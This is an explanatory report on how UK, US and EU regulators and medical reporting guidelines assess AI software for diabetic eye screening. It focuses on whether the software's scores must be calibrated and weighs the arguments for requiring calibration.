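In England, a primary grader examines every patient's photographs. A second grader normally checks the photographs that show disease and a random 10% of the normal ones, and a third settles disagreements. In 2024, the UK National Screening Committee, which advises ministers, received a proposal to replace the primary grader with software. The second grader would then see the patients whom the software flags or can't grade, plus a random 10% of those it clears. Checking that sample would show how often the software misses disease but would catch only about one in ten of the missed cases.

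The UK National Screening Committee doesn't currently recommend automated grading, according to its *UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence* (2026), although Scotland already uses a program called iGradingM for the first reading. The committee invited comments on a new evidence review until 3 August 2026 and planned to consider them before updating its recommendation.

The UK National Screening Committee's review, *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026), focuses on seven studies from Britain and similar countries. They contain 25 comparisons between a program and human graders, counted below.

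| Result compared with human graders | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity both similar or higher | 3 |
| Sensitivity similar or higher, specificity lower | 13 |
| Sensitivity lower | 9 |

Some of the comparisons cover any retinopathy and others only disease serious enough for referral, so the table can't be used to rank products. Some products also appear more than once. RetinaLyze matched human graders on both measures at one threshold but had lower specificity than they did at another, even though the network was the same. A result like this therefore describes a network at a particular threshold and no longer applies if a hospital changes that threshold.

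The largest of the seven studies tested eight products on 202,886 screening visits in North East London. Three of them (EyeArt, EyeCheckup AI and a program from NEC) were about as sensitive as human graders for disease that needs referral, and this held across age and ethnic groups. All three had lower specificity than the human graders, so they would send more healthy people to the second grader. The review notes that nobody knows how second graders would respond to the extra cases.

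The reference diagnoses in that study were biased towards the primary human grader, probably because no one rechecks most of the photographs that this grader calls normal. Any disease the grader missed would also be mislabelled as normal in a calibration check, which could make a well-calibrated network look overconfident.

The review concludes that the best products are ready for evaluation inside the NHS. That evaluation would report results by screening centre, age, sex and ethnicity, and would continue to monitor the software because most products get regular updates. The review also summarises a 2025 specification for adoption in England, which requires software to be at least as sensitive to sight-threatening disease as the current state of the art, perform adequately in subgroups, maintain patients' outcomes and be cost-effective. A program that reports only "disease" or "no disease"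 could meet all these conditions.

Two of the committee's general criteria for screening come closer to calibration. One requires a known distribution of test values in the target population and an agreed cut-off. A programme can meet it with scores that aren't probabilities, but it has to look at the scores as well as the final yes or no. The other covers screening that aims solely to give people information for a choice, as with Down's syndrome, and asks for evidence from high-quality trials that the test "accurately measures risk". This amounts to a calibration requirement, and it applies where people receive the number itself. Eye screening aims instead to find people who need treatment.

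A product also has to comply with medical device law, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces. The Medical Devices Regulations 2002 require a device to perform as its manufacturer intends, but they set no minimum sensitivity, specificity or calibration for diagnostic software. A manufacturer should therefore need to show that its scores are calibrated if it sells them as probabilities of disease, but not if it promises only a referral decision. In September 2025, the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

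### What American law requires of retinal software

The United States has a rule specifically for software that screens photographs of the eye. It appears in *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices* of the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations (text as of 13 August 2026). The manufacturer must test the software's sensitivity, specificity, positive predictive value and negative predictive value, and give a confidence interval for each. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, and the negative predictive value is the share of cleared patients who don't.

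The rule also covers several problems that can spoil a calibration study. If one patient contributes several images, the analysis can't treat them as independent without a good reason. The manufacturer must measure how much results vary with the user and the camera, and must have a protocol describing the level of technical change that could affect safety or effectiveness. But the rule doesn't require a reliability diagram, a calibration slope or any other comparison between scores and outcomes.

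Predictive values provide some of the same information as calibration. According to figures quoted in the British review, 12.3% of people with diabetes aged 12 and over in the UK had sight-threatening retinopathy in 2017. Suppose software with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 80% screens 1,000 such people. It flags 105 of the 123 with the disease and 175 of the 877 without it, so the positive predictive value is 37%. It clears 720 people, of whom 18, or 2.6%, have the disease. These two rates resemble the points on a reliability diagram with two bins, one for flagged patients and one for cleared patients, but the software gives no probabilities to compare them with. A doctor who knows the rates can still tell a flagged patient that the chance of sight-threatening retinopathy is about 37%.

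That figure holds only where prevalence is similar to that in the manufacturer's study. The rule requires the label to describe the study's patients and clinical setting, so a hospital can at least recognise a mismatch.

Two well-known products regulated under this rule don't report a probability of disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR in 2018 as the first autonomous system for detecting retinopathy. It gives a primary care doctor one of two results: it has detected more than mild retinopathy and the patient should see an eye specialist, or it hasn't and the patient should return for screening in 12 months. FDA's *K203629* (2021), a letter to the manufacturer about a later submission, lists the product under the same rule. EyeArt, the subject of FDA's *K200667* (2020), reports that it has detected disease, that it hasn't, or that it can't grade the image.

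The rule would also allow a product that displays a score, because the label must state what the device outputs and whether that output is qualitative or quantitative. The label must also summarise clinical performance "for each output". This requirement is clear for a yes-or-no device, but a score between 0 and 1 can take many values, and the rule doesn't specify how to summarise performance across them. A manufacturer could choose a threshold and report sensitivity and specificity there, without reporting how often patients with a score of 0.70 have the disease.

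More detailed advice may come from the FDA's general guidance on AI-enabled devices, published as a draft in January 2025. Al-Faruque (2025), in *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*, describes a 67-page document that covers a product's whole life, including its user interface, risks and data. The draft was still not final on 30 September 2025, according to BABL AI's *FDA Unveils Draft Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). In one agenda, the FDA put the final version on its B-list, which is for documents it will publish if it has the resources. Such guidance doesn't bind manufacturers, so even a final version couldn't make calibration compulsory by itself.

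### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. Medical software is high-risk if device law requires an independent body to assess it, as it does for most software that supports a diagnosis. Articles 13 to 15 contain the duties most closely related to calibration.

Article 13, on transparency, requires the instructions to state the system's level of accuracy and how it was measured, and to help the user interpret the output. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it, which includes understanding its limits, interpreting its output correctly and overriding it. The article mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life but doesn't set a minimum or prescribe a measure.

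None of the three articles mentions calibration, so a manufacturer could declare sensitivity and specificity and argue that it has complied. That argument is strong for a product that shows only "refer" or "don't refer". It is weaker for one that shows a doctor "0.97", because the doctor can't interpret this number correctly without knowing how often patients who receive it have the disease. The duty to help users interpret the output could therefore require calibration data for such products. This is an inference from the wording, and a regulator or court might read it differently.

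These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. They were due to take effect in August 2027 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed this to 2 August 2028. Until then, the main obligations come from the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which requires diagnostic devices to be accurate enough for their intended purpose and manufacturers to state the limits of that accuracy. As with the British rules, the purpose the manufacturer states for the device determines what has to be accurate.

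### What reporting guidelines ask of authors

Hospitals often learn about a network from a published study before they see any regulatory document. Reporting guidelines list what such a study should contain, and they differ in how they treat calibration.

TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, covers models that estimate the probability of a current disease or a future outcome. It asks authors to name the measures and plots they used to assess performance, and gives discrimination, calibration and clinical usefulness as examples. They should report the results with confidence intervals, including for important subgroups, and say whether the model outputs a probability or a class and how they chose any threshold. If they corrected for a rare class in the training data, they should explain how and say whether they recalibrated the model afterwards. Readers can then judge whether class weighting has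 inflated the scores.

STARD-AI, published in 2025, covers studies of diagnostic accuracy. It builds on an older checklist for medical tests, whose items include the cut-off, a table of test results against true diagnoses, and estimates of accuracy with their precision. CLAIM, published in 2020 and updated in 2024, covers AI in medical imaging. Its items include performance measures, their statistical uncertainty and an analysis of misclassified cases. A study could report all the items listed here for either guideline without checking whether 80% of the patients who score 0.80 have the disease.

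Which guideline applies depends partly on how researchers describe their network, even if the network and its scores are identical. If they call it a prediction model, the relevant guideline is TRIPOD+AI, which covers calibration, but if they call it a diagnostic test, they may follow a checklist concerned mainly with correct and incorrect results. This may help explain why calibration checks are fairly common in studies that predict the return of liver cancer and rare in some areas of diagnostic imaging.

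A reporting guideline can also improve only what authors report. It doesn't set a minimum standard of calibration for the network, so a paper that reports an ECE of 0.20 has followed TRIPOD+AI better than one that reports only an excellent AUC. It also doesn't cover the product a hospital buys, which may use a later version of the network or a different threshold from the one in the paper.

### Should regulators require calibrated scores?

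The case for requiring calibration is strongest when a doctor or patient sees a probability, such as "70% risk of melanoma", because sensitivity and specificity don't measure whether that probability is accurate. On the retinal photographs from India, almost every method met the 85% and 80% minimums, even though the ordinary network's confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy. Approval based on those minimums alone would have allowed doctors to see its confidence scores without anyone having checked them.

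Calibration can also help when the software shows only a yes or no. A hospital that wants to move the threshold can use calibrated scores to predict how many patients it would then miss. With uncalibrated scores, it would have to collect confirmed diagnoses first.

One argument against requiring calibration is that many products never show their scores. A manufacturer could rescale all the scores and move the threshold to match, which would change the calibration but not which patients the software flags. A calibration rule for such a product would therefore not affect anyone's care. Another argument is that human graders could not be held to the same rule, because they record a grade and not a probability. The British programme can compare software with its graders on sensitivity and specificity, which is the comparison it needs to decide whether one could replace the other.

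Certifying calibration also has a practical drawback, because calibrated scores become wrong when prevalence changes and an approval can cover only the population in the manufacturer's study. A change in prevalence alone does not affect sensitivity or specificity, although these can also differ between hospitals. A buyer who relied on an official certificate of calibration might skip the local check that would have exposed the error.

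Regulators would then have to choose a measure and a limit. The popular limit of 0.05 for the expected calibration error (ECE) has no clinical basis. Requiring good calibration at the clinic's own decision threshold makes more sense, but small companies might struggle to recruit enough patients with scores near it.

These objections are convincing for software that gives a yes-or-no output at a threshold the hospital can't change, but much less so for software that displays a probability. The difficulty of measuring calibration doesn't justify showing patients an unchecked probability, because a manufacturer without enough data can leave it out. The dependence on prevalence is a reason to publish the prevalence and the definition of disease with the calibration results, so that a hospital can make the correction itself.

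A rule could therefore depend on what the user sees. American labels must already state whether an output is qualitative or quantitative. For a quantitative output, the FDA could interpret "performance for each output" as the observed disease rate in each range of scores, with confidence intervals and narrower ranges around the recommended threshold. For a yes-or-no output, the existing measures would be enough if they are calculated at the threshold in use. If a hospital may adjust the threshold, the manufacturer should report sensitivity and specificity across the permitted range.
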